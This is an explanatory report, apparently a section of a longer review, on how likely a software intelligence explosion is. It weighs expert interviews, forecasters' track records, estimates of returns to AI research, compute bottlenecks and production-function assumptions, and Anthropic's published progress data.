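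Twenty of the 25 people interviewed counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computation as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

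The 16 did not necessarily think an explosion unlikely, since someone who gave it a 70% chance could still mention a shortage of chips as a reason for doubt. Field and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, and their definition of an intelligence explosion did not hold hardware fixed. The definition also described the result as "exponential growth", which an r of exactly 1 would produce.

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need new breakthroughs. Academics were also more skeptical of explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected any change to be gradual.

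The interviewees offered explanations that favor each side. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

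Views on AI do not divide simply between industry and universities, however. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI, whether they worked in industry or academia. The difference that Field and colleagues found may be limited to a few frontier companies, or may result from how they chose participants. Ten of the 25 joined through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts made at a training program for AI safety researchers. More than half of the 22 people who signed Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion list a university affiliation, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

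Two earlier studies were smaller. David Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI in 2024 about which research tasks AI would automate and when. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five researchers about a hypothetical company whose AI research was already fully automated. The second study appears to be the five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden used for the initial speed of software progress, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for one of their multipliers. If so, these five people's guesses have influenced published probabilities of a software intelligence explosion more than the AI Impacts surveys, which thousands of people answered.

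The same disagreement came up at an expert workshop that the research center CSET held in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Who has forecast AI well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

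In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused Todd of buying into company hype. But Todd's forecasts of AI capabilities, which extended existing trends to the end of 2026, also turned out to be too slow.

The other panels made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved just two that no earlier model had, which makes this example less dramatic. The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Patel described GPT-6 as able to solve problems of that kind.

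The website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes their combined forecast as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* presents the survey as a way of tracking a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, so the survey probably attracted people who already followed AI closely.

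This record is a good reason to expect automation of AI research sooner than superforecasters do, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens after that. Every forecast that Todd could score covered a period when people still directed the research and companies kept buying chips. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI in 2026 could still be right that r is below 1.

The forecasting errors are only indirect evidence about r. Unexpectedly fast progress, like early automation, is evidence for a high r if it came from better software but not if it came from more chips, and benchmark scores and revenue don't show which was the cause.

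The 18 months of scores also provide few independent tests, because the benchmark and revenue results all depended on AI improving surprisingly quickly. In such a period, the most optimistic group will usually score best. Company leaders would have scored much worse if progress had stalled.

Superforecasters in METR's pilot gave an 8% probability of accelerated AI progress, rising to 18% if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects on the schedule METR set. If their only error was expecting such AI too late, correcting it might therefore raise their estimate to 18%. They would need a separate reason to go above 50%, and a record of predicting benchmarks could not provide one. METR's question will be resolved by the start of 2029, making it one of the first forecasts of accelerating AI progress that can be scored.

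## Measured returns to software research and what they imply for the probability

Forecasters' records are weak evidence about r. Comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown gives more direct evidence. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then all at Epoch AI, tested several ways of making this comparison. Davidson's later estimates start from their computer vision result of 1.4. That result is often cited in favor of an explosion, though Erdil later gave a large software-driven acceleration only a 10% chance of happening within ten years.

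### From publication records to a value of r

For computer vision, Erdil and his co-authors used training efficiency as the output, which had doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. As the input, they used the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning, taken from the research database OpenAlex. They then fitted the growth equation to these two measures.

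If output and input each grow at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. Greenblatt's corrected calculation uses this shortcut. Here it gives 1.45, which means the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

The shortcut gives no margin of error and can mislead when growth is uneven, so Erdil and colleagues also used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior for r centered on 1, with 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 37. They gave more weight to the combinations of λ and β that best explained the observed progress. This produced a median r of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42.

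All of this narrowing came from a single observation, the total gain in efficiency over the decade. The interval is valid only if the growth equation describes the field, and one observation isn't enough to test that. The data also constrain r much more tightly than its two parts. For λ alone, the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.

Chess allows a better test because the open-source program Stockfish has detailed records. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day. Fitting the full model to these data gave an r of about 0.83. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gave 2.4, almost three times as high.

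This is a good reason to distrust the shortcut, which most estimates for language models use. It is weaker evidence that r is below 1 for AI research, because Stockfish is only one program and its input is measured in computer tests, not researchers.

More data doesn't always make these estimates more precise. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly changes in US productivity, but productivity and research effort had risen almost in parallel, so the 66 data points gave only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Estimates for AI have a similar problem, because chips, staff and software have all grown quickly at the same time.

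### How much of each estimate lies above 1

The last column of the table is an added calculation. It interpolates between the published percentiles, except for chess, where it assumes a bell curve around the central estimate.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | about 12% |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | about 55% |
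| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | about 86% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | about 78% |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | over 95% |

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if the software does the research that improves it. SAT solvers don't do research on SAT solvers, so the high value in the last row implies nothing about an explosion in that field. That value also has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues took a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware, and assumed that algorithms had also doubled in efficiency every two years. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice an AI needs, not how much computation.

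Anson Ho returned to the question in a 2025 essay with Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI's newsletter, which added language models. Chan and colleagues cite the essay's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so at least 95% of the probability is above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. If both medians are 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates, about 73% of the probability for computer vision and 60% for reinforcement learning is above 1. Higher medians would raise both shares.

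Taken at face value, publication records therefore support a probability of at least 60% that r is above 1, and over 95% for the kind of AI that matters most. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 58% is slightly below the low end of this range.

### Measuring effort inside AI companies

Publications are a poor measure of the work at AI companies, which spend heavily on computation and don't publish everything. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated research effort at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computation two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, assuming that a company divides its budget according to how much each input contributes. With these weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that training efficiency tripled each year, so dividing the logarithm of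 efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r of about 0.96.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their calculation, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is exactly 1.

Both results depend on how fast algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated about sixfold, which is towards the top of that range. The table's last column is an added calculation of r, assuming research effort triples every year.

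| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Main training run, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Main training run, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All software, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.63 |
| All software, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

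The highest estimates of r are probably too high, because they combine a recent rate of progress with an older rate of growth in research effort, and effort has also been growing faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this mismatch by taking the rate of progress from a 2024 study, but their r of 1 therefore describes a time when AI did little of the research.

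They also used the result to ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, for the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, productivity rose by only 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

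This conclusion depends on the same disputed rate of progress. With an r of 1.63, the threshold would be a little over 9% per point, and with an r of 2.10 it would be only about 7%, so the engineers' estimate would mean progress was already self-sustaining. The calculation is more useful for tracking how close the loop is to the threshold than for estimating what happens after full automation, when a better model would improve all of the research.

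### How the same data support different probabilities

Researchers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about how to correct them. The table lists the main problems and the direction in which each correction would move r.

| Problem | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| The count of researchers leaves out other fields and institutions | Up if the missing research grew more slowly, down if it grew faster |
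| Training efficiency understates the value of more capable AI | Probably up |
| The data leave out improvements made after the main training run | Up |
| The cost of running AI may have fallen faster than the cost of training it | Up |
| Growing computation made some software gains possible | Down |
| Research needs computation for experiments, which would stop growing | Down |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | Down |

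A count of language researchers misses some of the research that language models depend on. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some layers of a network, and this idea owes a great deal to work on computer vision. Adding all of computer vision to the count would also be wrong, because most of it has nothing to do with language. Only growth rates matter for r, so leaving out a field doesn't change the estimate if that field grew at the same rate as the ones counted.

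The same problem affects the estimates from company data. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r above 0.96. But academics' ideas may matter less, since they might not work at the scale of the largest models.

Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Measuring that instead could change the estimate of r substantially. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of this came from cheaper hardware, but if even the 9-fold decline were mostly due to software, r would be higher than estimates based on training efficiency.

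Most people who correct for capability raise r, as Davidson does, because a smarter researcher can be worth more than a second ordinary one. Ho and Whitfill point out that the correction could also lower r, because output might have grown more slowly if researchers measured it as intelligence instead of efficiency.

These choices greatly affect the computer vision estimate. Without corrections, the probability that r is above 1 is about 86%. Replacing Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time with OpenAI's 16 months, as Davidson and Houlden did to allow for a fixed scale of hardware, multiplies every value of r by 9/16. This lowers the median to 0.81 and the probability that r is above 1 to about 20%. Also doubling r, to account for more capable AI, raises that probability to about 91%. Correcting only for experiments, with computation making up two thirds of research effort, gives a probability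 of less than 5%.

The correction for hardware scale has the most direct support of these, because it comes from comparing two measurements of progress in the same field. But the two studies used different methods, which could explain part of the gap. The doubling for capability is based on small experiments and studies of human workers. A forecaster could reasonably use both corrections, but few people could claim to know either one to within a factor of 1.5, and an error that large is enough to move r across the threshold.

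Limits on software affect how long an explosion lasts more than whether it starts. If r falls linearly to zero over ten orders of magnitude of software improvement, as in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an r that starts at 1.44 drops below 1 after about three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold improvement. The loop can produce that much only if it starts before earlier research has made much of that improvement.

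The computer vision data alone are compatible with probabilities from less than 5% to more than 90%, depending on the corrections applied, and most of the published disagreement about r fits inside that range. A forecaster who is unsure which corrections are right has little reason to choose a probability near either end.

### The tenfold speedup in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated from the uncorrected estimates that progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. With these values, once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software makes progress 1.31 times as fast.

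The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The high value probably reflects how little information the data provide about λ. It doesn't affect r, but it has a large effect on timing.

The table repeats the calculation with Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 but without their separate adjustment for experiments. It starts from the same doubling time of 4.5 months.

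| r | Months to a tenfold speedup, λ = 1.40 | Months to a tenfold speedup, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 | 60 |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' average) | 17 | 37 |
| 1.9 | 11 | 23 |

With the lower λ and the average r, the speedup takes about three years and requires 20 doublings of software, a millionfold improvement. With Chan and colleagues' λ, it requires only nine doublings, an improvement of about 500-fold.

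They also assume that r stays constant. If r instead fell linearly from 1.39 to zero over 11 orders of magnitude, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the distance to the limits, it would drop below 1 after about three orders of magnitude. Even with λ at 1.40, progress would then peak at about 4.6 times its starting speed and never reach ten times that speed.

The calculation is too cautious because it starts at today's pace of software progress, and millions of AI researchers would probably make that pace much faster immediately. If the initial jump were eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's median, the further tenfold speedup would take about two months instead of 17.

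The calculation also leaves out limits on computation and data, so the 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly an r of 1.39 could matter.

### Experiments instead of more models

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had already learned much of what they could from theory and existing data, and that experiments were now the best way to make progress. They thought better statistics wouldn't be enough.

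The data were poor, and they also doubted the growth equation. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

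The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the model that limits how much a sudden large increase in researchers can speed up progress, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Ord adds that using a fixed power of A is an assumption. Other equations also allow growth to accelerate, but they make different predictions far outside the range of past data. An r measured correctly over a few doublings might therefore be a poor guide to the next twenty.

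Ho and Whitfill suggested three kinds of experiment:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new data and algorithms, to find out how much software progress comes from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Researchers have started on two of these. Patel and Han's comparison of data sets and model designs is an experiment of the first kind. If better data also matter more than better designs in frontier models, r depends heavily on whether AI can keep improving data without human help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* addresses part of the question about scale, at least for the transformer.

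Randomly assigning computing budgets would provide the most direct evidence on r. Past data can't separate the effects of labor and computation because companies increased both together, and they probably increased them most where research looked promising. Random assignment would remove both problems. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed an experiment with random amounts of both labor and computation among the data they wanted from AI companies, though they acknowledged that it would be expensive.

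Erdil's objection to the surveys would also apply to a trial inside one company, because teams with small budgets could learn from colleagues with large ones. A trial lasting a few months would also provide little evidence about whether ideas get harder to find after software has improved a thousandfold. Only a few companies have enough chips to run tests at the scale of the largest models, so outsiders would depend on them to publish the results.

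Cunningham and colleagues suggested two cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, which would also be closer to the situation after automation. Or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The survey would be easy to run, but the answers would be guesses, like those from the informal polls that supply the compute share in several published forecasts.

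## Limits from experiment compute and unautomated tasks

AI companies have always expanded labor and computation together, so forecasters have to assume a production function, a formula for how much research effort a given mix of the two produces. The choice of formula alone can change the estimated probability that r is above 1 from over one half to almost zero. Forecasters face a similar problem with work that AI can't yet do, where people are the scarce input.

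### Fixed shares and hard ceilings

Let K be the computation available for experiments, L the research labor and E the research effort they produce together. The simpler formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, is

E = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is the compute share, which Greenblatt put at 0.4. With K constant, every doubling of labor multiplies effort by the same factor, however much labor a company already has. The compute share therefore scales r down once, by a factor of 1 − γ, and has no further effect.

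The other common formula assumes a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

E = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows. Effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × K, which adding labor cannot raise.

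Suppose that γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and labor grows to 100 while computation stays at 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, effort rises to 100^0.5, or 10. Under CES with ρ at −0.4, it rises to (0.5 × 100^(−0.4) + 0.5)^(−2.5), or about 3.9, and it would stay below about 5.7 however much labor grew.

The last two columns of the table are an added calculation. It starts from Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r and reduces r more when additional labor would help less. Their distribution has a median of 1.2 and assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal shares.

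| ρ | σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | Ceiling | Median r at that point | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 10 | none | 1.2 | 58% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 | 0.93 | 47% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 0.68 | 33% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.33 | 0% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0% |

The loop can stop accelerating long before research reaches its maximum speed. With ρ at −0.2, the median r is already well below 1 when effort has reached only 6 out of a possible 32.

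The ceiling also depends on γ, the initial weight on computation. With ρ at −0.4, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 56. Companies' computation has grown much faster than their staff, so if the two are complements, labor may now be the scarcer input. In that case, equal weights would understate the ceiling.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research from how companies respond to price changes. If companies switch heavily to computation when it gets cheaper relative to researchers, one can probably replace the other. Companies that keep the same mix probably need both in fixed proportions.

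Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, span 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models to the data.

The baseline model counts all the computation a company uses for research. As computation became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee. The model's estimate of σ is 2.58, so extra labor can make up for a shortage of chips. An explosion then requires only that λ/β is above 1, with no deduction for the compute share.

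Whitfill and Wu's "frontier experiments" model counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models. Training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without more experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

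In the frontier experiments model, better algorithms don't remove the limit from experiment compute. An algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the leading model's training run twice as efficient. The company can use the gain to train a better model, and an experiment near the new frontier then needs as many chips as before.

The two results imply very different probabilities. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs give a λ/β of 0.6/0.25, or 2.4. With their usual uncertainty range, the chance that this ratio is above 1 is about 90%. If the frontier experiments result is right, the chance of an explosion is close to zero. A forecaster who thought the two models equally likely would estimate about 45%, but good evidence on whether small experiments are enough could move their estimate most of the way to 90% or to zero.

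Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computation, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the frontier experiments model, the number of experiments a company can run is therefore constant by assumption. Training computation also appears on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of its almost perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

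The baseline model uses better data, but its estimate isn't stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, which is close to the second row of the table, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. With only the data since 2020, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. The baseline model also seems to leave something out, because adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if the model is correct.

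Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. Several years of such data from multiple companies could replace the assumption of a constant ratio.

### Davidson's reply on compute

Davidson responded to the argument based on other industries in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these values would limit software progress to between 2 and 100 times its current speed.

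Davidson thought a limit below 10 was implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With unlimited superhuman researchers, a company could choose better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. A washing machine factory would gain much less from extra thinking. His best guess for AI research was a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

He also gave several reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They often come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They measure the value of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

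Davidson seems to have given most weight to the argument that a company needs only one way to improve AI without much computation. The company might extrapolate from small experiments, improve scaffolding or have AI systems generate useful data. The CES formula describes research that stalls when any essential input runs short, so it may not apply if researchers can switch to another method.

He also argued that experiments need less compute as software improves. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments and the amount of AI labor then both grow as software improves. If they grow at the same rate, the ceiling disappears whatever the value of ρ.

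The frontier experiments model excludes this possibility, because only experiments near the size of the leading models count. Davidson replied that the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ slightly below 1, because the number of researchers also grew during those years and larger training runs made some algorithms more valuable.

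Davidson concluded that compute was unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. He argued that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 matters little at first and becomes large only after labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This understates the effect on acceleration. With 1,000 times the labor and equal weights, a ρ of 0 (Cobb-Douglas) makes research 32 times as fast, while a ρ of −0.2 makes it 10 times as fast. If r starts at 1.2, a ρ of −0.2 pushes it below 1 after labor has grown only about fivefold. Research would still be very fast, but it would be slowing down. Davidson's conclusion therefore needs more support than a mild ρ, such as an argument that experiments will need less compute over time.

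He put a "very tentative" 10–40% on an explosion happening despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year, without more hardware. The other 60–90% includes the chance that compute blocks an explosion, but also the chances of a slow start, an r that is too low for other reasons, and software running out of room to improve.

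Davidson and Houlden's later simulation, which had no compute ceiling, gave a 57% probability of about three orders of magnitude in a year and 18% for about ten. The probability for five should fall between those figures. Davidson's range overlaps with that interval, so a reader can't work out from these numbers how much he subtracted for compute.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Small experiments are less useful if an algorithm's value depends on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The advantage is about 6-fold in training runs of 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17, and about 91-fold when extrapolated to the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017.

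A very small experiment would therefore have underestimated the gain by a factor of 15, but researchers would still have chosen the right design. They would have more trouble with an algorithm that doesn't improve performance at small scale, or even hurts it. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to predict which of these algorithms were worth testing at large scale.

Scale-dependent algorithms also make past software progress look faster than it would have been with fixed chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the company reports that its algorithms have become 3.3 times as efficient.

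To estimate progress on fixed chips, the company should instead test the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 amount of computation. In Davidson's example, the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, so the gain is only 2.5-fold. This correction would lower r by about a quarter.

Davidson expects the real correction to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This is a guess, and he asked companies to publish the data needed to check it. Even if he is right, the larger cut of about 44% that he and Houlden made for a fixed scale of hardware still applies. They made that cut to public measurements covering a decade in which computation grew enormously.

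### Anthropic's account of its own progress

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about how AI companies could limit their pace. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but that computation was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covering the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and that Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that in a single run.

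The statement about algorithms makes an explosion somewhat more likely. If leading models can keep improving without much larger training runs, experiments near the frontier don't have to need much more compute, which weakens the assumption behind the frontier experiments model. But it doesn't show that r is above 1. Even with an r of 0.5, software could account for most of the growth in capabilities if research effort grew fast enough.

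Kaplan's statement about computation points the other way. Companies need computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's algorithms improved while its chip supply was growing. If computation is the most important input, the compute share may be above one half, which would lower r under Cobb-Douglas. But even a very important input can be replaceable, so the statement doesn't establish that σ is below 1.

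The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's recent acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong reason to give researchers more compute when AI makes them more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

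Tadepalli uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on computation. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, while doubling only labor multiplies it by 1.46. Acceleration at a company that is still adding chips therefore overstates what AI labor could achieve with a fixed number of chips. METR's finding about bottlenecks has the same limitation, because Anthropic can respond to a shortage of computation by buying more.

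### Tasks that still need people

Unautomated tasks matter for unconditional estimates and for models in which an explosion can begin before full automation. An estimate that is conditional on full automation already assumes that no such tasks remain, so lowering it to account for them would count the same difficulty twice.

In the strictest case, research requires every task in a fixed proportion, and Amdahl's law limits the speedup. If a share h of the work still needs people, research can become at most 1/h times as fast. This limit eventually stops the acceleration if h stays constant, but it rises as long as h keeps shrinking.

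How fast h has to shrink depends on r. If r is 1.2, research effort must grow at least 1.78-fold with each doubling of software to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so in the strict case h must fall by about 44% each time software doubles. If the last few tasks take much longer to automate than the earlier ones, the loop slows even though AI already does nearly all the work.

Davidson and several co-authors modeled growth with research on both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, fast enough automation in both areas could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This counters the claim that any remaining human task must prevent one. But hardware research also produces better chips, which can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the result doesn't show that an explosion could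 happen on a fixed stock of chips. It also gives no probability that automation will be fast enough.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model holds chips and human labor fixed. An explosion occurred in 49% of its simulations based on recent AI progress. AI was probably taking over tasks fast enough to support an explosion, while its efficiency at tasks it could already do was improving at a rate very close to the threshold. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. In this model, the remaining human tasks are therefore a smaller reason to doubt an explosion than the pace of ordinary software improvements.

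Tadepalli's 49% estimate leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop the loop. A forecaster who gave this a 30% chance in cases where the loop would otherwise accelerate would lower the estimate to about 34%. The same deduction would be too large for Davidson and Houlden's 58%, because their r already includes a compute share of one half and separate reductions for fixed chips. Some authors also subtract for the time it takes to train new models.

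## How forecasts moved after reasoning models and coding agents

Reasoning models and coding agents both led forecasters to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software on their own, became useful for long tasks over the next two years. Far fewer forecasters changed their view of whether r would be above 1 once AI research was fully automated, and those who did had weaker evidence for the change.

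### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated by fitting several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes about half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

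*METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's 2026 revision of that measure, puts its growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The author's median for AGI was three years away. But the author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a sizable share of spending on computation. While that share was small, companies could expand this training much faster than their total stock of chips. The resulting gain brings automation nearer, but it can happen only once and is only weak evidence about r.

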